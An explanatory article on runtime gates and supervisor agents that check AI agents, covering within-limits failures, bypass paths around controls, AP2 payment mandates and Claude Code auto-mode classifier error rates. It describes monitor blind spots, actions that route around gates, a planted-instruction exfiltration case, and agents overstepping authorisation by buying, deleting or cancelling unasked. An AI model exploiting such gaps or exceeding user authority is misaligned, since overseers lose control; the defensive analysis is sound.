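# Supervisor agents that check AI agents at runtime, and the failures in which every output is within limits

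## What a supervisor agent does and which failures pass its checks

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that acts over several steps using tools, which may let it search a database, run commands on a computer or pay a supplier. Companies that give agents such powers often have a second program check the agent's actions before they take effect. A monitor is any program that observes an agent while it runs and can flag, block or escalate its actions. A supervisor agent is a monitor that is or contains a language model. The non-profit Partnership on AI argues that agents need new forms of failure detection because they can change their environment, and that the need for real-time detection depends on an action's stakes and how reversible it is.

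The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) calls supervisor agents "guardian agents" and gives them three roles. Reviewers check AI-generated output for accuracy and acceptable use, monitors track actions so that a person or another AI system can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions during operation. Only protectors can stop an action by themselves. Gartner estimates that companies spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardian agents and forecasts that the share will be 5–7% in 2028 (IT Brew, 2026).

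A purchasing office might leave its routine buying to agents. They may order only from approved suppliers, and may spend at most $5,000 per order and $50,000 per month in total. The supplier list and the $5,000 cap apply to each order separately, while the $50,000 limit applies to all of a month's orders combined. Most problems arise with rules like the monthly limit.

### From proposal to effect

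An agent in this office cannot buy anything directly. The model produces text, some of which is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. For instance, a call might use the "place order" tool to request 400 boxes of bolts from an approved supplier for a total of $4,800. The software around the model passes the call to a gate, a deterministic check that allows or rejects a tool call before it takes effect. The gate checks that the supplier is on the approved list and that $4,800 is within the $5,000 limit, then allows the call. The ordering system then sends the order. This is the commit, the moment when an action takes effect in the world or in a shared record. The supplier's confirmation goes back to the agent for use in its next step. The call and its result both go into the trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results in one run.

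*Soteria* (2026), a planning and enforcement system for language-model agents, separates proposing a tool call from committing it. The system first stages a proposed call by matching it against the agent's plan, then commits it only after a policy has approved its final arguments. If the staged call would break a specification, the system clears it and returns the reason to the model, which tries again. A network timeout after approval also leads to a retry. But if the tool runs and its result contradicts what the tool should have achieved, such as a cancelled reservation that is still marked active, the whole system halts, because the tool descriptions that the checks rely on are then wrong.

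Once an agent's action is committed, the loss from a mistake depends on the action. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which leave very different losses after all refunds and cancellations. A gate acts before the commit. A monitor that reads the trace afterwards can still raise an alarm, but for some actions it will be too late to prevent the loss.

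### What the monitor has to go on

Monitors of this kind read an agent's tool calls, their results and sometimes its written reasoning, but they have no access to why the agent produced these outputs. An order for 400 boxes looks the same whether the agent worked out the need correctly, misread a table or copied last month's order. The agent's explanation can't settle which of these happened, because it is also an output. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that does not use the agent's own account and works from a separate recording of the calls, their arguments and their effects.

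A wrong call can therefore look normal. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a test of a simple monitor with a layer that steps in at the second formatting or tool error. The researchers corrupted calls in 374 cases but kept them valid in form. The layer stepped in in 3.2% of these cases, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption. The corrupted calls execute normally, so the monitor has no error to count.

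*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither a cleverer monitor nor additional monitors can close the gap if they read only the same record. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but only one has stayed true to its goal. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input in both cases and must return the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. The paper's example is a bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year. Reading the citing paper cannot establish whether the cited paper exists, but searching the literature can. The equivalent in the purchasing office is going to the shelf to check.

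### The definition of a within-limits failure

Let a₁ to aₙ be the actions of a run, in order. A per-action check f gives a verdict on one action. It may consult the present state of the records, such as the supplier list, but it keeps no memory of earlier calls. Where the office uses several such checks, f stands for all of them together. R is the rule that the office wants the run to satisfy, and it applies to all the actions and to w, the state of the world. A within-limits failure is then a run for which

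f(aᵢ) = pass for every i from 1 to n, while R(a₁, …, aₙ; w) = broken.

Suppose the gate checks only the supplier and the $5,000 cap, and an agent places twelve identical orders of $4,800. The first ten bring the month's total to $48,000, and the eleventh takes it past $50,000, to $52,800. A check that depends only on a call's arguments cannot stop the eleventh order without also stopping the first, because the two calls have the same arguments. Lowering the cap helps only if something also limits the number of orders. To keep 100 orders a month within $50,000 by a cap alone, the office would have to set the cap at $500, and it could then buy very little.

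Whether a sequence of orders counts as a within-limits failure depends on f. If the ordering system writes a running total into the records and the gate reads it, the eleventh order fails its check and the case becomes an ordinary violation. In an office where the gate has no running total to read, the same orders all pass, and the failure is within limits.

R also covers more than a run's final state. *AgenTest* (2026), a method for finding where agents break business rules, describes a run that does what the user asked and leaves a valid reservation in the system, although the rule allows changes only at the owner's request. An inspector who looked only at the final record would find nothing wrong with it.

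*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) states the limit of per-action checks as a theorem. Let g be 1 if any single action in a run breaks a fixed rule and 0 otherwise, and let A₀ be the set of runs that are admissible under the conditions on which the agent received its permissions. According to the theorem, no function of g can determine whether a run belongs to A₀. The proof uses two runs, one in A₀ and one outside it, that both have g = 0.

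As stated, the theorem requires only that A₀ is not empty and does not contain every possible run. This requirement is too weak, because if the admissible runs are exactly those without a forbidden action, g identifies them perfectly. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that A₀ includes some condition on the run as a whole. With that assumption, which the monthly limit in the office satisfies, the result is sound. Fernandez also claims that every practical enforcement system judges actions one at a time. This is harder to accept, since a gate that keeps a running total does not, and neither does the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built.

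### Five sources

In the purchasing office a within-limits failure can come about in five ways.

| Source | In the office | What the single call leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Order | An agent pays an invoice before the goods arrive. | What has happened so far |
| Sum | Twelve orders of $4,800 make $57,600 in a month. | The other orders |
| Fit | One agent orders metric bolts, another orders inch nuts. | The other agent's purchase |
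| Premise | An agent places an order based on an outdated stock record. | What is on the shelf |
| Drift | Prices paid rise 1% a week, about 68% in a year. | What the office used to pay |

These failures can occur even when the agent isn't trying to evade its monitor. HINTBench (2026), a benchmark for agent failures without an attacker, has criteria that include steps in the wrong order, skipped checks before an irreversible operation, and the use of outdated state from earlier in the run. Order can matter even when each call is acceptable on its own. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads database records and then updates an external project page, each under a task that permits it. Because the read comes first, the update may send sensitive data outside the company, and only a rule about the combination of calls leads to a block.

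A monitor can catch many more violations if it remembers earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are evident from the proposed call and its arguments, from cumulative ones, which can be recognised only by relating the call to earlier events. For example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Midway, instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all in order. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when its stored state from earlier steps was removed. This drop is good evidence that stored state helps a monitor catch cumulative violations. However, the 80 cases were scripted variants of only 16 attack templates, so they say little about the catch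 rate an office should expect with ordinary mistakes.

Replacing the gate with a person does not help much if that person sees only the same single step. In the same work, twenty volunteers who saw a short description of the next action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Another twenty, who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log of events, approved 39.

Sums and mismatches become more likely as agents multiply. Mohammadi describes fifty purchasing agents that watch the same supplier and all decide to buy when its prices jump, each within its own cap, until together they hold a position that nobody approved. For mismatches, the relevant idea comes from *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026). Its subject is the loss of a constraint's force as work passes between agents: the constraint still stands in a prompt or a summary,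 every agent looks compliant, and yet it no longer governs the action that matters. The bolts and nuts fit this description if the engineer's request specified metric threads and the second agent received only the words "matching nuts". (The paper calls this loss "constraint drift", which is a different thing from a slow rise in prices.)

The five categories overlap. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that allocates capacity in a 5G mobile network and moves it, a little at a time, away from the part reserved for public safety. Each reallocation passes its local check, but the network eventually misses its mandated recovery time. This failure could be classified as either sum or drift.

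In Fernandez's simulation of drift, the share of harmless reading and querying among an agent's calls fell from 72% to 26% while the enforcement signal stayed at zero. The signal had to stay at zero because the agent had no forbidden tool to call and never came near the limit on delegation, the only other rule. The simulation illustrates the definition, but it does not show how often real rules would miss real drift.

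### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers who study accidents in chemical plants and spacecraft met this problem long before language models. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson of MIT recounts an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. As instructed, the programmers had made the computer leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so it stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents went into the atmosphere.

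Every part had worked as specified. Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this a component interaction accident because it arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any of them. In the book's terms, a component fails only when it does not meet its own requirements. The book's other example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, as expected, and the software was programmed to treat such signals as touchdown. The software shut down the engines during the descent, and the spacecraft crashed.

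Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can establish a valve's reliability by examining the valve, but can judge whether it is safe only by knowing the plant around it. More reliable parts would not have prevented the reactor accident, since a better sensor would have reported the low oil just as promptly. The system lacked a constraint on how the parts interact, such as a requirement that cooling always keep pace with the catalyst. Leveson also describes how safety can erode slowly. Before the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, the plant's owners cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff over a long period, and no single decision removed the margin of safety. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) makes the stronger claim that most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability.

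The parallel with agents is close but not complete. The reactor's computer had written requirements, and it clearly met them. An agent works largely from instructions in ordinary language and, as *AgenTest* observes, often lacks the explicit business rules of conventional code. An agent that orders from an outdated stock record may simply have made a mistake, since a careful buyer would have checked the date. Within-limits failures therefore include both Leveson's interaction accidents and errors by a single agent that nobody had written a check for.

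## Checks on one action: amount, scope and authority

The easiest monitor to write is a gate that considers one tool call at a time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, current records) → allow or reject

The function does not call a language model or change any records. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result. If there are several gates, the software runs them in order and stops at the first rejection.

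A gate for the purchasing office could look like this:

```
gate(tool, args, records):
    if tool is neither "search catalogue" nor "place order":
        reject "tool not permitted"
    if tool is "place order":
        if args.supplier is not in records.approved_suppliers:
            reject "supplier not approved"
        total = args.quantity × records.price(args.supplier, args.item)
        if total > $5,000:
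            reject "order above $5,000"
    allow
```

The gate calculates the total from the supplier's price list, because an agent could enter the wrong one. For 400 boxes of bolts at $12 a box, the total is $4,800, and the gate allows the order.

A gate also needs a rule for what happens when it fails, for instance because the price list has no entry for the item. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a bug in a gate cannot block legitimate work. For an office that spends money, blocking the call seems better, since delaying an order by a day usually costs less than placing one that nobody checked.

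This gate tests the tool, the recipient and the value. A gate can also restrict data, for example by letting the agent read price lists but not the payroll. All of these tests concern what the agent may do in general, so an order can pass them even if the manager asked only for a quote.

### Whether the user authorised this purchase

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes the same problem in online shopping. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. Many websites let applications act for a customer through OAuth, a standard protocol in which the application presents an access token, a piece of data that the site accepts as proof of permission. A token that the customer approved weeks ago can still permit a checkout today. The retailer accepts the token and completes the sale, while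 the instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent. Afterwards, the retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, is meant to close this gap with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the main specification, defines two. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate covers the payment, and the parties that handle the money verify it, including the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the card details or other means of payment.

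Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate applies to one particular checkout. An open mandate contains constraints that a later checkout has to meet. If the user is present, they see the finished cart and approve the closed mandates directly. If not, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates from its understanding of the task. In the specification's example, these are for one pair of a certain shoe from a certain merchant, for at most $200.
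2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on deterministic software without a language model, shows the draft to the user and signs it once the user agrees. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. Later, the agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for this cart, at $199, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the signed cart, a short code computed from its contents, so neither of them fits a different cart.
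5. The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with the user's constraints and releases a payment token. The merchant does the same with the Checkout Mandate before completing the sale.

The verification in the last step must run in deterministic code, even if the company uses a language model for the rest of its dealings with the agent. Each verifier therefore runs a gate, as defined above, with the user's constraints as its rules. AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires a verifier to treat a constraint as broken if it does not recognise that constraint, which is stricter than what Reddy and colleagues chose for failing gates.

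AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints. A verifier can check six of them from the mandates it has received: the payee, the amount, the payment instrument, the payment service, the date, and the link to the right Checkout Mandate. The other two limit how often the agent may reuse a mandate and how much it may spend in total, so a verifier has to keep track of earlier payments to check them. Even the amount can be misread, because the maximum is supposed to be a whole number of cents but the page's own example sets it to 100.50. A verifier that read this figure as cents would refuse a $2 purchase, and one that read the 20000 in the shoe example as dollars would accept a $20,000 purchase.

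Under AP2, the user who wanted only a search would not have signed a mandate for a shirt, and a merchant that follows the protocol would refuse the order. This is an improvement on a general access token. But the agent drafts the mandate from its own reading of the request, and the specification doesn't say how. If the agent drafts a purchase when the user wanted a search, the only safeguard is that the user might notice the mistake on the trusted surface before signing.

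An old mandate could also allow a purchase the user did not ask for. Suppose the user signed an open mandate for a shirt last week, and it is still unused and unexpired. Today the user asks the agent only to compare prices. The agent chooses which mandate to present, and a purchase under last week's would still satisfy every constraint. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in the shoe example last one hour. Short expiry times make this case less likely but do not rule it out.

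Luitel proposes that every request carry a reference to its specific task, and that the retailer check the purchase against the limits the user approved for that task. The retailer could then detect the old mandate, because its reference would belong to a different task. Luitel says AP2 meets some of the requirements for tying authority to a task, but does not settle who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

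These standards are still changing. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, still has a pre-release number. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing its own way to show the parties to a payment what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

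### Four gates around an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues measured what gates add to an agent that already has written rules to follow. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent can look up and change bookings, and a policy document states which changes it may make. The tools do not enforce this policy. For example, the cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation.

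Without gates, an agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs (five runs of each of 50 tasks). In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error. An operator reading the trace of such a run would see a normal conversation and a completed task.

With four gates, success rose by 12.4 points to 42.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 4.0 to 21.2 points). A replication with fifteen new runs per task produced almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, getting 26% of tasks right in all five runs, up from 8%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate fired at least once, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be due to chance.

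The researchers also audited the individual gates. They pooled rejections from several runs and counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not make the blocked change.

| Gate | What it rejects | Firings | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flown segments forbid | 161 | 161 | 100% |
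| Read before write | Changes to a record that the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | Baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against policy | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Because a gate is deterministic, a badly written rule produces the same mistake each time the situation comes up, so each gate needs its own audit.

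Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. They had tested the four gates together with a fifth candidate, and the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. However, the drop was only 2 points, whereas removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. If the cancellation gate were responsible for nearly all of a 12-point gain, removing it should have lowered success by much more. The evidence for the overall gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that one gate produced most of it.

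The cancellation gate, which checks only the booking and not the conversation, clearly helped in a task where a customer gave the agent false information to get a cancellation. All 16 runs with the gate succeeded, compared with at most one in 16 without it. But blocking an action does not guarantee that the agent completes its task. In another task, all five runs failed because the agent kept triggering a gate's rejection instead of finding a permitted plan.

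Gates added little in two control experiments. In the benchmark's retail part, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes and return an error. With gates added, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance and that the researchers largely attribute to a bug in one of their rules. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly, a gate never fired in 200 entries. Companies that can build a rule into the tool itself therefore don't need a separate gate.

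The evidence that the gates help a stronger model is weaker. With gpt-5.2, the same four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the result was not replicated. The gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, so this model still attempted forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues tested no later model. Newer models may attempt fewer forbidden changes, in which case the gates would catch fewer.

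The study has other gaps. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them only on the tasks they were written for. They did not try simply stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. A gate also gives a reason with each rejection, and some of the gain may come from the agent using that reason to plan again.

### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate can reject only the calls that pass through it. If the purchasing agent can also run shell commands, it might use one to order from a supplier's website, and the gate in front of the "place order" tool would never receive the order. The agent may do this without intending to avoid the gate, because the command was the first method that worked.

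Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how much of an agent's activity different controls cover. They list 15 paths by which an action can reach its effect, including calls to a remote tool server, direct network connections, scheduled jobs, and background processes that keep running after the call that started them ends. They also distinguish eight arrangements of controls. One has no controls, and the others place them in a gateway in front of the tool servers, in the harness (the software that runs the model and its tools), or in the kernel (the core of the operating system). In each test, they replayed the same 15 actions without a language model and compared the control's log with the record from a separate sensor in the kernel.

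A gateway in front of remote tool servers checked only the calls to those servers. Also blocking outgoing network connections prevented two more actions, without any decision by the gateway. Controls inside the harness checked all seven tool calls in the test. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials, all took effect unchecked. Adding a gateway to the harness's own permission checks did not change this.

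The kernel-level control, ActPlane, gave nearly the opposite result. It allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight, which were the seven tool calls and one network transmission. A harness control and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run this combination. A kernel-level control has access to file paths and network addresses but not to the content of a request, so it could block every connection to a supplier but could not apply the $5,000 cap to an order.

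The 15 test actions cover only four of the 15 paths. The conclusions about the rest come from an analysis of the designs, which found that five paths bypass every control outside the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues also count an action as "checked" if it passed a point where a control could decide on it, whether or not the decision was right. By this measure, the faulty baggage gate has full coverage of the calls it receives.

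For the purchasing office, a practical solution is to make the ordering system the agent's only way to buy. The company can keep the supplier passwords inside that system, where the agent cannot read them. Mandates have a similar effect on the merchant's side, because a merchant that requires one will ask for it however the order arrives.

### What a check without memory can enforce

Suppose every call passes through the gate and the gate's rules contain no mistakes, but it checks only the call and not the records. Let A be the set of calls it allows. The gate then accepts every sequence of calls from A, in any order and with any number of repetitions, and no other sequence.

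One of these calls might be "pay invoice 1047". The gate has to treat every repetition of it the same way, as with the identical orders that broke the monthly limit. No choice of A therefore allows the first payment and blocks the second.

By the same reasoning, a gate that checks only the current call can enforce a rule if and only if the runs that break the rule are exactly those containing a call that would break it on its own. The condition is necessary because the gate treats each call as if it were the only one in the run. It is sufficient because the office can let A be the set of calls that comply on their own. The $5,000 cap meets the condition because a single order above the cap breaks it and no number of smaller orders does. "Pay each invoice once" does not, since each payment would be fine by itself. "Pay only after the goods have arrived" also fails, because a payment on its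 own breaks the rule but the same payment after a delivery does not.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lists "double spend" as a threat, in which an agent approves several valid checkouts under one open mandate. An agent told to buy one pair of shoes could buy a pair at each of two permitted shops, and each purchase would satisfy the limits on item, merchant and amount. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that its check on the items does not support splitting an open mandate over several checkouts, and that any future version that does must consider how to prevent duplicate orders. For now, AP2 forbids the agent to present another mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but are not required to.

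This leaves much of the responsibility with the shopping agent, the part most likely to make the mistake. As a remedy, AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having deterministic code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. To prevent double spending, this code would have to keep a record of what has already been signed.

A simpler fix for the invoice is to let the gate read the current records. The payment system marks invoice 1047 as paid when the payment commits, and the gate allows a payment only if the invoice is unpaid. The gate therefore rejects the second call, even though it is identical to the first.

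A gate that reads the records can enforce any rule whose relevant history is in them. More exactly, if a run that breaks the rule always does so at a definite call, the gate can enforce the rule as long as the rule permits the same next calls after any two permitted histories that leave the same records. If two histories leave the same records but require different verdicts, the gate must get one of them wrong, as Li and colleagues showed for monitors in general.

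Reddy and colleagues define their gates as functions of the call and the database, but the read-before-write rule from the airline test also needs a log of the session, because looking up a booking does not change the database. Monitors that follow the order of actions keep such a log. The monthly limit likewise needs a running total. A gate can also approve two payments for the same invoice if the calls arrive together, because the invoice is still marked unpaid when each call is checked.

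Records can also be wrong or ambiguous. A supplier might send the same bill twice under different numbers, leaving the office with two unpaid invoices for one delivery. The gate could look for invoices with the same supplier, amount and date, but it would also stop the second of two genuine orders that happen to match. A gate that reads an outdated stock record will approve an unnecessary order.

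Some rules can't be written as a comparison of fields. Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a program can decide from the arguments and the current state, which excludes policies that need interpretation or human judgement. In the purchasing office, "order what the engineer asked for" needs interpretation. If the engineer wrote "the same bolts as last time, but for outdoors", the agent should order bolts that resist rust. An order for plain bolts would still have an approved supplier, a valid item number and a total under $5,000.

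## Language models as supervisors: what a second reader can catch

Unlike a gate, a language model can read the engineer's request, compare it with the order, and work out that bolts for outdoor use should resist rust. A company can therefore place a supervisor agent behind the gate as a second reader for outputs that no fixed rule covers.

### What the supervisor receives and returns

In the purchasing office, the supervisor's prompt (the text that the model receives) could contain the buying policy, the engineer's request, the proposed order and the part of the trace that shows how the agent searched the catalogue. The prompt also asks for a verdict in a fixed format that ordinary software can act on:

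```
verdict: block
reason: The request is for outdoor use. Item 2210 is plain steel
        and will rust.
```

The software holds the order until the verdict arrives, then either sends the order or returns the reason to the agent. Unlike a gate's result, the verdict can change from one run to the next, and nobody can check it by reading a rule. The office therefore has to estimate the supervisor's error rate from a sample of orders whose correct verdicts it already knows.

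The AI company Anthropic has published such estimates for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users accept 93% of these requests. In "auto mode", a classifier that runs on one of Anthropic's language models decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action takes the following path:

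1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. Every other action, such as a shell command or a call to an outside service, goes to the classifier. It answers only yes or no at this stage, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
3. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it gives a final verdict.
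4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty default rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and instructions for judging whether the user authorised the action. A fixed rule can't make that last judgement. Anthropic gives two examples from its log of internal incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The agent's command was valid in both cases, so a gate that checked only the tool and its arguments would have let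 it through. The classifier should block both, because its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, since the agent might persuade the classifier by claiming, for example, that a branch is its own. It also removes the results of tool calls, which can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

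If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell, with the tool results removed, whether the agent found the job in a query or made it up.

Delegation creates a similar difficulty because the second agent receives its instruction as if a user had written it. A classifier that reads only the second agent's record will label the task as authorised. In the office, an engineer might ask for 40 boxes of bolts and the first agent might tell the second to order 400. The second agent's order would match its instruction. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the user's original words are still available for comparison.

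### Error rates in auto mode

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" set contains real cases in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Error counted | Yes-or-no stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
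| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most false alarms, but it also reverses some correct blocks. The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but also the least certain. It amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes errors that nobody noticed, which a classifier may well miss more often.

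In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not mentioned a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the code. The classifier could also mistake an earlier approval of a similar action for consent. A supervisor in the purchasing office might make the same mistake if the manager approved a $4,800 order on Monday and the agent placed another on Tuesday. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

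Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

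This is strong evidence that people who answer a long series of prompts make poor supervisors. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers with something at stake, because the testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the overeager actions involved a doubtful reading of what the user wanted.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

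### Choosing which steps to read

A supervisor model adds cost and delay to every step it reads. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SupervisorAgent, a system that oversees teams of agents and is mainly a way to save money. It reduces both cost and delay by using a simple filter, with no language model, to check each step. The filter calls the supervisor only if a tool returns an error, the agent seems to be wasting effort, a result is longer than 3,000 characters, or one agent reports its finished work to another.

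The supervisor then receives W = (N, Q_g, Q_l, T_l, S). N is the agent's name, Q_g is the overall task, Q_l is the agent's part of it, T_l is a record of the agent's recent actions with summaries of their results, and S is a summary of the latest step. If the concern is wasted effort, the supervisor also receives the trace of all the agents. Depending on the problem, the supervisor can approve the step, add a hint to the result, replace the result with a corrected or shorter version, or start another agent to check the facts.

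Lin and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The agents answered 50.91% of the questions correctly both with and without the supervisor. With the supervisor, total use of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, fell by 29.68%, from about 528,000 to 371,000 per question. The lower figure includes the tokens the supervisor used.

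Accuracy fell to 47.88% when the researchers removed error correction and to 48.48% when they removed hints about wasted effort. These drops are only about five and four questions, so they are weak evidence that either function improves the answers. Scores also fell slightly on a reading test and on one of two programming tests. Lin and colleagues say the supervisor sometimes shortens a result too much, which can remove a detail the agent needed.

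The filter is the main obstacle to catching within-limits failures, because the supervisor never reads a step that meets none of the filter's conditions. An order for the wrong bolts produces no error and a short confirmation, so it would usually pass unread. With the settings for GAIA, the filter triggers a review after five identical tool calls in a row and at every eighth step. The twelve orders of $4,800 would therefore trigger a review at the fifth order if the agent placed them one after another, but perhaps not if it searched the catalogue between them. An office that wants to catch wrong purchases has to send every order to the supervisor and save money by reviewing fewer searches.

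### When the deciding fact is missing

Even a supervisor that reads every order can judge only from the facts it receives. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for when those facts are enough. It is a single-author preprint from a company, Tote AI, but its main theorem is short enough to check by hand.

Let X be the set of possible states of the world, or "worlds" for short. In world x, C(x) is the set of valid actions and Ω(x) is what the decision maker observes. A deterministic policy π chooses one action for each observation. The observation-aliasing theorem states that a policy with

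π(Ω(x)) ∈ C(x) for every x in X

exists if and only if, for every observation y that can occur,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over all x with Ω(x) = y.

A policy can always act correctly if and only if, for each observation, at least one action is valid in every world that produces it. The policy makes a single choice for each observation, so that choice must be valid in all of those worlds. Conversely, if such an action always exists, the policy can choose it.

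Suppose the stock record shows 20 boxes of bolts, and the office orders 400 more whenever fewer than 100 are left. In world x₁ the record is right. In world x₂ a delivery of 400 boxes arrived yesterday and nobody entered it, so the shelf holds 420. The agent observes "20 boxes" in both worlds. Then

C(x₁) = {order}, C(x₂) = {do not order}, and C(x₁) ∩ C(x₂) = ∅.

No policy based on the record can be right in both worlds. A supervisor with the same record will find that stock is low, that the agent followed the reorder rule and that the price is within the cap. Approving the order is wrong in x₂, and blocking it is wrong in x₁, where the engineers would then run out of bolts.

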